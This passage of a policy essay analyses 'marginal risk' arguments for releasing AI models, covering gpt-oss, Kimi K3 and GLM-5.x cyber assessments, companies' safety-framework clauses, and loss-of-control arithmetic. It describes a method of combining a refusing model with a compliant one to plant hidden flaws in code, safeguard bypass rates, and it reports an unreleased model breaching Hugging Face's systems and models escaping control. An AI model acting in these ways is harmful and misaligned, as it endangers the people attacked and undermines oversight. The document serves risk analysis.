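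Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had asked the right two questions, provided that a bad answer to either would have stopped the release. If a model must be both below the threshold and little better than existing open models, the comparison with other models can only make the rule stricter. But if passing one test is enough, a developer could release a model above the threshold as soon as a competitor had released an equally dangerous one. OpenAI got reassuring answers to both questions, so nobody outside the company knows which rule it was following.

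Mowshowitz also pointed out that the argument relied heavily on the word "substantially", and that on at least one test the lead of gpt-oss looked substantial to him. A comparison of scores alone also doesn't show that gpt-oss made similar abilities cheaper to use. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b is small enough to run on a single powerful graphics chip. Mowshowitz wasn't sure that this matters to an attacker. But he saw that a developer could justify releasing a slightly better model because it was only slightly better, and that others could then do the same. He conceded that the small difference would not matter much if the other companies were going to release their models whatever OpenAI did.

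His main objection was that the release could cause a harm OpenAI had not discussed in its model card. Competitors can train their own models on the outputs of gpt-oss, a technique called distillation, and can learn from how it works. He expected Chinese developers to build on it quickly. If he was right, gpt-oss made later models better as well as adding its own abilities to the baseline. Comparing today's models cannot measure that effect, which is also hard to estimate because those developers were improving quickly anyway.

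### Kimi K3 and its government testers

In July 2026, a year after Kimi K2 had helped OpenAI make its case, Moonshot AI released a much stronger successor. The model's introduction on Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*, describes it as the company's most capable model and "the world's first open 3T-class model", with close to three trillion parameters. Advertising a model this way would make it awkward for a company to argue that the model adds nothing, even though a model can be new in its coding ability and ordinary in its knowledge of pathogens.

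Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published joint findings on its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the best American closed models and with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had been the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June.

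The assessment relied on two tests. In the first, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the strongest closed models step 28.5.

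If Moonshot AI had applied OpenAI's second question to hacking, the answer would have depended on the baseline. Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models but well ahead of the best open one. The closed models are also a doubtful baseline for what attackers can get, because the testers had turned off safeguards that are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. According to the trade publication TechInformed, Moonshot AI has since published the weights.

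The testers called their work preliminary. Their overall estimate for Kimi K3 was based only on the 41 browser flaws and was less certain than the estimates for other models. They do not describe any retraining like OpenAI's, so an attacker who retrained the weights might get better performance from the model. The simulated network also had no active defenders.

People can use the same kind of comparison to deny that a leading model is special. UK AISI and CAISI note that completing the simulated attack is "no longer exclusive to a small set of models", because four closed models had done it before Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 completed it in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. An attacker might get only one attempt against a network with real defenders. Someone who says an open model "can do it too" should therefore say how often, at what cost,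 and with how much help.

### The case for open weights

The industry's public defence of open models relies less on such comparisons. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter dated 24 July, the day after the findings on Kimi K3. Its first signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not sign. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August and read the letter as an attempt to prevent American restrictions on open models.

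Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or a small firm use advanced AI without training its own model or depending on one supplier, and that competition keeps prices down. They compare this with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and can hardly trace modified versions. But they oppose a ban because attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders need models of comparable ability to find and repair weaknesses. They add that closed models can also fail or be stolen, and that relying on a few of them would create single points of failure.

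The signatories assume that attackers have advanced AI and argue that defenders should have it too. They do not name any available model that would make another one safe to release, but claim that an open release can lower total risk. If a model prevents more attacks than it enables, its marginal risk is negative, even if it is far more capable than anything already available. The claim that a release can lower risk is stronger than the claim that it adds little, so it needs more evidence. The trade publication AI News observes that the letter cites no figures on incidents or on weaknesses found with open models.

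The argument is most plausible for cybersecurity, the subject of the letter's own example. A defender who runs a model on its own computers can search private code without sending it to another company, and no provider's filters will misclassify the work as an attack. But defenders need equal tools only to the extent that attackers have them. If the most capable closed models stay behind effective safeguards, publishing equally capable weights would give attackers and defenders a new tool at the same time, and defenders might need months to install the repairs. The argument is weaker in biology because nobody can update a population's immunity as quickly as a programmer can fix a software flaw.

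The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is close to Martin Casado's position. This is especially risky for open weights, because nobody can recall them once the harm has been demonstrated. The rule makes more sense if harm from one model counts as evidence about the next, since regulators could then act before a more capable release.

### A framework written for open releases

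Some developers of open models accept that they need stricter rules. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set out theirs in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. They say an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". They also complain that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

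The "cheap and accessible" standard requires more than the existence of a similar model. Tse and colleagues note that only well-resourced attackers can run and retrain the largest open models. A small model that matches a huge one therefore makes the same capabilities cheaper and more accessible, which was Mowshowitz's worry about gpt-oss. Someone can rent access to the huge model from a hosting company, but the host may be able to monitor their use.

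Their testing rules resemble what OpenAI did. Developers should measure what attackers could get from the weights after retraining them and compare this with what existing models and tools offer. They should also repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, later training, design, tools or manner of release. For example, a developer could not reuse a comparison it made for a closed chatbot when it publishes the weights or lets the model act as an agent.

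Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since anyone can modify it and nobody can monitor its use. Once a skilled team has removed the safeguards, ordinary users can download the result. OpenAI instead applied the same "High" threshold to gpt-oss as to its closed models. Its retraining accounted for attackers who improve the model, but not for the lack of monitoring. Because gpt-oss was close to o3, and o3 was close to "High", even a slightly lower threshold might have changed the result.

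The framework sorts models into three zones by overall risk. A model in the green zone can go straight to full release, one in the yellow zone needs a restricted or gradual release, and one that crosses a red line has to wait. Under these rules, a developer cannot justify releasing a model that crosses a red line solely by pointing to models already available. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, give the company's handling of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, as an example of gradual release. Because the model could be misused, Z.ai first gave it to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The procedure they describe is careful, but they do not report how capable the model was at hacking.

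One part of the framework conflicts with the rest. Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing a model needs on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive checks, while one well below them needs only lighter ones, such as simplified tests and industry self-regulation. Based on the British and American results, Kimi K3 would arguably qualify for lighter checks on hacking, although it was the strongest open model in those tests and once completed a simulated attack on a company by itself. Under this rule, an open model of any given ability will need less checking as closed models improve. Tse and colleagues warn elsewhere that small increases in risk can compound, and they ask developers to review periodically whether the thresholds are still right. To follow this advice, developers would also have to avoid relaxing their tests each time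 closed models pull further ahead.

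## When does one more equally capable model add no risk?

OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss partly by showing that other open models were nearly as good at biology. That comparison is reassuring only if attackers without gpt-oss would have done about as well with one of the others.

### The substitution argument

If one model refuses a determined attacker's request and an equally capable one answers it, he will use the one that answers. The safeguards on the first model then prevent no attacks, although they cost money and sometimes block legitimate users. For the same reason, releasing another unguarded model of equal ability gives him nothing he didn't already have.

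This reasoning fits in a short formula. Give each model a score from 0 to 10 for the help an attacker can get from it despite its safeguards. The help available to him is the highest score on the list:

help = max(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

Suppose an unguarded model scores 8 and a guarded one scores 2. If the guarded model's developer removes its safeguards and its score rises to 8, the maximum is still 8. The change adds no risk as long as every attacker can use the best model on the list and nobody can get more help than that model gives.

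Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for another equally capable model to add no misuse risk. Attackers must know about the less guarded model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely to hold, and they don't claim the list is complete.

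### Do attackers find the other model and switch to it?

A would-be attacker may not know which model would help him most. Williams and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who uses a well-known model because he has never heard of a more dangerous one. If the developer of the well-known model weakens its safeguards, the terrorist becomes more likely to succeed, even though the more dangerous model was already available.

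Suppose a popular chatbot refuses 1,000 people who want help with a fraud, and 900 of them move to an unguarded model. The safeguards stop the other 100. The claim that safeguards change nothing is strictly true only if all 1,000 switch. Even when nearly everyone switches, safeguards still matter if attempts are very common, as with fraud, or if a single success would cause a disaster such as a pandemic.

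The word "determined" matters because someone who has spent months planning an attack will probably try several models, but someone acting on impulse may give up after a refusal. Many of the volunteers in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial didn't use everything their models could do. They had less at stake than attackers, so this is only weak evidence that people underuse the tools they have.

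Publicity also helps people find models that refuse less. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set it. Such reports are useful to regulators and customers, but also to anyone whom another chatbot has refused.

Williams and colleagues think switching models is usually easy, but less so from a closed model to an open one. Using a closed model takes only a web browser. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A beginner might not be able to do that, and would then have to rely on a hosting company.

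The awareness and switching conditions come closest to holding for organised criminals and state agencies, which have technical staff and time to compare models, and are least likely to hold for novices. Many biology thresholds, including OpenAI's "High" level, are about the help a model gives to novices, so the substitution argument is weakest for the people those thresholds are mainly meant to stop.

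### What can an attacker do with two models?

If attackers can combine models, they may get more help than any single model gives, in which case the maximum in the formula is too low. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this with strong models that refused malicious requests (three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3) and weaker models that rarely refused (five open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families).

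In one experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to produce working software that contained a hidden security flaw. An attacker might slip such code into a shared project and exploit it later. They used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. They asked Claude to solve the problem, without mentioning any flaw, and then asked the weak model to edit the flaw into Claude's solution. Claude never received a malicious request that it could have refused.

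Claude 3 Opus never succeeded on its own because it refused to write or insert the flaw. Llama 2 70B, the largest of the Llama models, succeeded 2% of the time when asked directly and 3.3% when it did both steps itself. Together, the two models succeeded 43% of the time. Splitting up the task was not enough, as the 3.3% result shows; the attacker needed to combine Claude's skill with Llama's compliance.

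The gain depended on the weak model. Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B's rose only from 25% to 31%. Four of the five weak models did best when paired with the strongest Claude, and Jones and colleagues expect the problem to grow as both kinds of model improve. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the code worked and contained the flaw, and Claude 3 Opus to write the problems. The exact percentages may therefore not carry over to real attacks, but these choices can't easily explain a jump as large as the one from 3% to 43%.

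This experiment supports the objection to the substitution argument only indirectly, because Jones and colleagues did not combine two equally capable, unguarded models, the case developers mean when they say an equivalent is already available. They note that an attacker gains nothing from copies of the same model and benefits only when models have complementary strengths. Their result may even help the developer's argument a little. If attackers can get useful work out of a guarded model by asking innocent questions, its refusals protect people less than they appear to, and removing them would do less additional harm.

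However, two equally unguarded models can still complement each other, as the gpt-oss comparison suggested. Suppose an attack has ten steps. One model gives an attacker a 90% chance of success at each of the first five steps and 50% at each of the rest, and the reverse is true of another model. With either model alone, the attack succeeds about 1.8% of the time (0.9^5 × 0.5^5). An attacker who uses each model for the steps it is better at succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Adding the second model makes the attack about 19 times as likely to succeed, even though the two models would have the same average benchmark score.

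Jones and colleagues recommend testing a model in combination with others for as long as people can use it, because any new release could make an old model more useful to attackers. This recommendation applies to developers of guarded models too.

### Accidents and loss of control

The formula with the maximum describes an attacker who chooses among models. Many people harmed by AI were not looking for a dangerous model. Someone in a mental health crisis may get bad advice from whichever chatbot he uses, and the safety of other chatbots makes no difference to him. Total harm from accidents is therefore a sum over all users.

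Suppose 10 million people use a careless chatbot, which seriously harms one user in 100,000 a year, and another 10 million use a careful one, which seriously harms one in a million. Together they seriously harm 110 people a year. If the careful company drops its safeguards to match its rival, the total rises to 200. The company can't excuse the 90 extra cases by pointing out that its rival was already as careless, because those 90 people were not using the rival's product.

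A new chatbot is a slightly different case because it may take users from existing ones. It adds accidents if it attracts people who would otherwise not have used AI or draws users from safer products, but it can reduce them if its users come from a more careless competitor.

With loss of control, each additional model is another chance for something to go wrong. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second such model could roughly double the probability of an escape (to 1.99%, if the chances are independent). Escaped models could also make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code. Similarly, each additional laboratory that works with a virus is another place from which it could leak. Some people in biosecurity argue that one more laboratory adds relatively little risk when several already have the virus, which may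 be true of the risk from the knowledge its research produces.

### When every developer can say the disaster would happen anyway

The risk that one more developer adds can still be small if disaster is already very likely. In an online debate about marginal risk, one participant imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Any such system has a 90% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it doesn't pursue the goals its developer intended. The first system to appear determines the outcome, because an aligned one would stop the others from doing harm. The probability of disaster is therefore the chance that at least one developer builds such a system, multiplied by the 90% chance that the first one is misaligned. For three developers this is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9.

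| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Any of the three developers can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points to the danger, given the other two. But the three contributions add up to only 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk, because the causes overlap, as they did for the key shop and the kiosk. If two developers stopped together, the chance of disaster would fall by 17.28 points, three times the sum of their separate contributions.

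The calculation treats the other developers' behaviour as fixed, so it can't show what an agreement between them would achieve, and it ignores the pressure that an additional competitor puts on them. If the third developer's arrival made everyone hurry, and each one's chance of failing at alignment rose from 90% to 95%, the total risk would be about 94.2%. The third developer would then have added 7.8 percentage points instead of 2.9. The calculation can also overstate the added risk, because it assumes that the developers succeed or fail independently even though they use similar technology. If all of them would succeed or none would, the risk would be 72% with one developer or with three, and the third would add nothing.

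The overlap in the example is large because the probabilities are extreme. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third adds about 0.98 percentage points to the total risk, nearly its full 1%. So a developer can use overlapping causes to excuse itself only if the total danger is already enormous, which is a poor reason to call a system acceptably safe.

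Courts have dealt with overlapping causes before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner can say that he would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect him, because they do not only ask whether the harm would have occurred without a particular defendant. It is uncertain whether judges would treat AI developers the same way, and Williams and colleagues do not attempt a full legal analysis.

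### Equally capable models can be unequally dangerous

A developer using the substitution argument has to name a model that matches its own in the relevant ability. Headline scores are a bad guide to whether two models match in this way. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, the leading open model when it appeared in June 2026, with two American closed models that had some of their safeguards turned off. The figures are percentages.

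| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| School mathematics competition | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Hard hacking exercises | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Building attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as the other two models on browser attacks, so an attacker who wanted a model for that purpose would find it a poor substitute. A developer that looked only at the science and mathematics scores would miss this difference and call the three models equal.

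Models of similar ability can also differ in how readily they help. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. But GLM-5.2 refused none of them, and the article describes open models as far behind on safety. An attacker may well choose a slightly weaker model that never refuses over a stronger one that does, so the weaker model can be more dangerous.

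Anthropic makes a similar case about GLM-5.3, which followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that it can build complete cyberattacks by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier, when only trusted defenders had access to that model. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though it can also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound, because the ability already existed in April and became much more dangerous when anyone could get it.

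Price changes the danger as well, because a cheaper model allows more attempts. UK AISI compared costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of hacking tasks. On the tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. With $1,000, an attacker could carry out 80 such tasks with one model and more than 3,500 with the other. (These figures use advertised prices, and UK AISI ran the open models on other companies' services, so real costs may differ.)

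The price gap is smaller for Z.ai's models. GLM-5.2 costs about half as much to run as its closed rivals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). On a general index of ability, GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 per task, against 63 at $2.34 for Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The substitution argument is therefore stronger for an expensive model when a cheap equivalent is already in use than for a cheap model that matches expensive rivals.

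Microsoft and NVIDIA argue in a joint paper that a system's risk depends not only on its openness but also on how people use the model and on the safeguards around it, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. This is true of a hospital that runs an open model behind its own filters, but an attacker who downloads the same model would run it without any.

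Releasing a model's weights is also permanent, so the existence of a closed model, even a badly guarded one, is a weak justification for an open release. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights in March because a rival's chatbot answers the same dangerous questions. In April the rival repairs its filters. The chatbot no longer answers those questions, but the weights are still on thousands of computers, so the release adds risk from then on, even if it added none in March.

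### Can a company check a competitor's model?

A company that cites a competitor's model to argue that its own adds no risk has to know how capable the competitor's model is, how well that model's safeguards work, and whether total risk would stay the same. Williams and colleagues think each of these is difficult to establish.

Developers can struggle to measure the abilities of their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Measuring a competitor's model is harder, because a company may have to rely on press releases and published scores, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Axios reported in June 2026 that its ability to work as an agent rivalled that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Two weeks later, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test whose questions CAISI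 had kept private, and similar overall to the six-month-old GPT-5.2. A company that had believed the June reports would have wrongly thought an equivalent model was available.

Safeguards are even harder to judge. SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused nothing. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. The two findings are probably compatible, because a model may refuse a request that states a criminal purpose and accept the same work as a technical exercise. Still, a company could choose whichever result suited it. CAISI tested a downloaded copy and warns that Z.ai's own online service might behave differently, especially on safeguards.

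Anyone can download an open model and test it, and the safeguards on a downloaded copy are easy to assess because a skilled user can remove them. With a closed model, an outsider sees only the answers. Its developer may keep the safeguards secret, and testers can't see whether the developer monitors accounts or reports suspicious users. A company might conclude that a rival has no protections when the rival is quietly banning the people the company is worried about. Some developers have evaluated each other's models, which may help, but they rarely have full access.

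Mistakes of this kind don't cancel out, because a developer needs only one suitable competitor. Suppose it examines ten models, none of which is both equally capable and less well guarded, and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any given one is. If the errors are independent, it has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of making this mistake at least once. Williams and colleagues add that bias and commercial pressure can lead a company to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'. A company that wants to save money will also tend to scrutinize evidence more closely when it suggests the company shouldn't.

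Even an accurate comparison soon goes out of date. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model's release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. Anyone who had relied on the July assessment now needed a new one that covered both the new model's abilities and any changes to Z.ai's safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks don't explain how the companies would carry out such checks or deal with the difficulties.

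## May a developer relax its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker?

A developer that finds a rival's model equally dangerous and less well guarded might go beyond mentioning this in a safety case and lower its own safeguards. The idea is nearly as old as safety frameworks. METR, which helped develop the first ones in 2023, warned that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and suggested that frameworks include an exception for that case. A company using the exception was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe.

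By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published a framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon take competitors into account mainly in the baselines they use to measure risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also written about changing their safeguards in response to what other companies do.

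### Anthropic's exception and what replaced it

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and a rival's poor safeguards alone would not have qualified. The example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, in a situation where AI would be useful for stopping it. Anthropic also promised to act only in consultation with governments.

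The October 2024 version was much broader. It applied if any developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because the extra risk attributable to it "would be small". If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and to invest significantly in persuading the American government to act. This wording remained until February 2026.

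The 2023 exception was a kind of self-defence, in which Anthropic would use AI to avert a disaster, whereas the 2024 exception relied on the argument that the harm would happen anyway. The 2024 exception also let Anthropic act on a forecast. If Anthropic had lowered its safeguards in March because it expected a rival to release a dangerous model in May, and the rival had then delayed until December, Anthropic's model would have been the only dangerous one on the market for nine months.

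In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, two of the GovAI researchers who had analysed competitor clauses, explains that the old policy started from a high level of safeguards for future models, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not keep up. The new policy starts from a lower level, which Anthropic will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also stopped describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks acceptable. That commitment had implied that Anthropic would pause if necessary. The new policy also turned protection against theft by state-backed attackers into a recommendation to the whole industry.

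Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also promised to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its existing AI Safety Level 3 measures, whatever its competitors did. The old exception disappeared because the company no longer had the obligations it applied to.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out what the company will do in certain competitive situations. The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. The last row of this table is not in the appendix and covers the situations that the other rows leave out.

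| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
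| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Any other situation, such as one careful rival and one careless rival, both close behind | No promise to delay |

The situation in the last row may turn out to be the most common. Suppose Anthropic has five relevant competitors, and each has an 80% chance of giving strong evidence that its risks are contained. If the chances are independent, there is only a 33% chance that all five will do so (0.8^5). If even one does not, Anthropic's promise to match the other four no longer applies. Its promise to delay when it is ahead is also limited, because the delay uses up the lead. If a rival were six months behind, Anthropic would have about six months to make its model safe.

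The promise to adopt a competitor's better safeguards is more encouraging because it uses comparison to raise standards. Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy it.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then, leaving the promises in the appendix essentially unchanged. In April 2026 it added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, which Anthropic (2026) called a clarification of what had always been true. By July it had added that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Outsiders can quote this back at Anthropic, but it is much weaker than a promise to pause.

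A change in July to the definition of a highly capable model may matter more. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model can meet the definition either by being able to replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost or through the doubled pace of AI progress described earlier. Anthropic explained that steady or slowing progress would not count as acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. So AI systems could do much of the research, offsetting a slowdown from other causes, without triggering the promises to delay.

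### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI had no such clause in its first framework, of 2023. It added one in April 2025, in a section headed "Marginal risk" of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*. The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" ability in one of the areas OpenAI tracks, such as biology or cyberattacks, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it does the following:

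- confirms rigorously that this has happened;
- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledges the adjustment publicly;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's;
- shares information to support that last claim.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those Anthropic set in 2024. Anthropic did not promise to confirm its judgment rigorously or to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, though it did promise to lobby for regulation, which OpenAI did not.

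Public acknowledgement is the easiest condition for outsiders to check, and probably the one most likely to make OpenAI hesitate. The judgment about overall risk is much harder to check, because OpenAI does not define a meaningful increase, and any added risk looks smaller when the existing risk is larger. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post announcing the change, repeats the conditions but does not explain how OpenAI would measure the increase.

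The requirement to stay more protective stops two companies that follow it from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The company with stronger safeguards may relax them to just above the other's level, but the other cannot then cite this to justify going lower. The requirement does less when a third company has hardly any safeguards, because every other company can then relax its own to just above that level. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards completely, so even a modest filter on a closed model would be more protective. The requirement is therefore weakest when someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, which is one of the most likely situations in which a company would invoke the clause.

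Sharing information can also weaken safeguards, because a company that explained in detail how its filters work would help people get around them. OpenAI might reasonably show the details only to a government or an independent auditor, but then the public would have to trust whoever had seen them.

Press coverage of the clause was cautious. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned it alongside reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Shorter reviews make it harder to believe that OpenAI would find time to rigorously study a competitor's model, though they don't show that the company planned to use the clause.

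OpenAI may soon replace the text. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was rewriting its framework, after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems and another, Astra, approached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Axios did not report any plan for the marginal-risk section. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new procedures, including safety cases and a safety review before each stage of a model's development, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by then.

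### Google DeepMind and the value of acting alone

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols in the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It could have used that sentence to excuse almost any failure to adopt them, because some organisation will always be doing less. Google DeepMind removed the sentence in September 2025.

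In the September version, Google DeepMind argues more narrowly that certain safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. Besides comparing its security with that of public models, it may adjust its recommended level of security against theft if the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

Google DeepMind's argument is reasonable when applied to model theft, as is the European Code's exemption for models weaker than one that can already be downloaded. But a company could not use Google DeepMind's argument to justify weaker protection against accidents, because a chatbot's users depend on that chatbot's own safeguards.

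Williams and colleagues could not analyse other companies' frameworks in as much depth as Anthropic's and OpenAI's because they contained too little detail. They do point out that Meta's decisions could affect safeguards at other companies. Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold, so it may release some with fewer safeguards. Other companies compare their models with those already available, including Meta's, and might then lower their own safeguards.

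### Has any developer used one of these clauses?

No developer is publicly known to have invoked a provision that lets it relax its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. OpenAI would have had to announce doing so. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it was preparing for, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, "has not yet arisen".

Competitors' behaviour has still had an effect. A company can decide against a new safeguard because its rivals don't have one, and outsiders won't notice because it hasn't lowered any existing safeguard. A company can also change its policy before it needs the exception, as Anthropic roughly did in February 2026. Critics of the rewrite said that employees had described the old policy to them as tying the company to the mast, and that a commitment isn't binding if the company can rewrite it at any time.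 Defenders replied that the policy had always contained an exception and that everyone had expected the policy to change. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader of the 2023 policy would have had little reason to expect Anthropic to drop the implied promise to pause.

### Why the companies want this freedom

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that one firm's restraint achieves little if others don't follow. OpenAI argues that a dangerous release by another developer raises the baseline risk and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Anthropic goes further and argues that restraint could make the world less safe. If one developer paused while others trained and released models without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

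A company that argues restraint achieves little has to show that attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The claim that restraint does harm requires evidence that the company's position as a leading developer makes other companies or governments behave better, or that its safety research depends on having the most advanced models. This second claim is harder to test, and the company has an obvious interest in believing it.

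In the post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that governments had since begun to require such frameworks. But Anthropic said it had also hoped that a model reaching a capability threshold would convince governments and other companies to act. Its biology tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high either, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the matter. Meanwhile, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

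Anthropic also thought that it could not meet the higher safety levels of its old policy on its own. It cited RAND's finding that the strictest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made the higher levels easy to reach by defining them loosely, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

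Williams and Freund describe another difficulty with the old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it, and the public could have got a misleading picture of the danger. This is another reason to report the size of a risk separately from the decision about what to do. But this difficulty would apply equally to a company with no rivals, and it doesn't by itself justify promising fewer safeguards.

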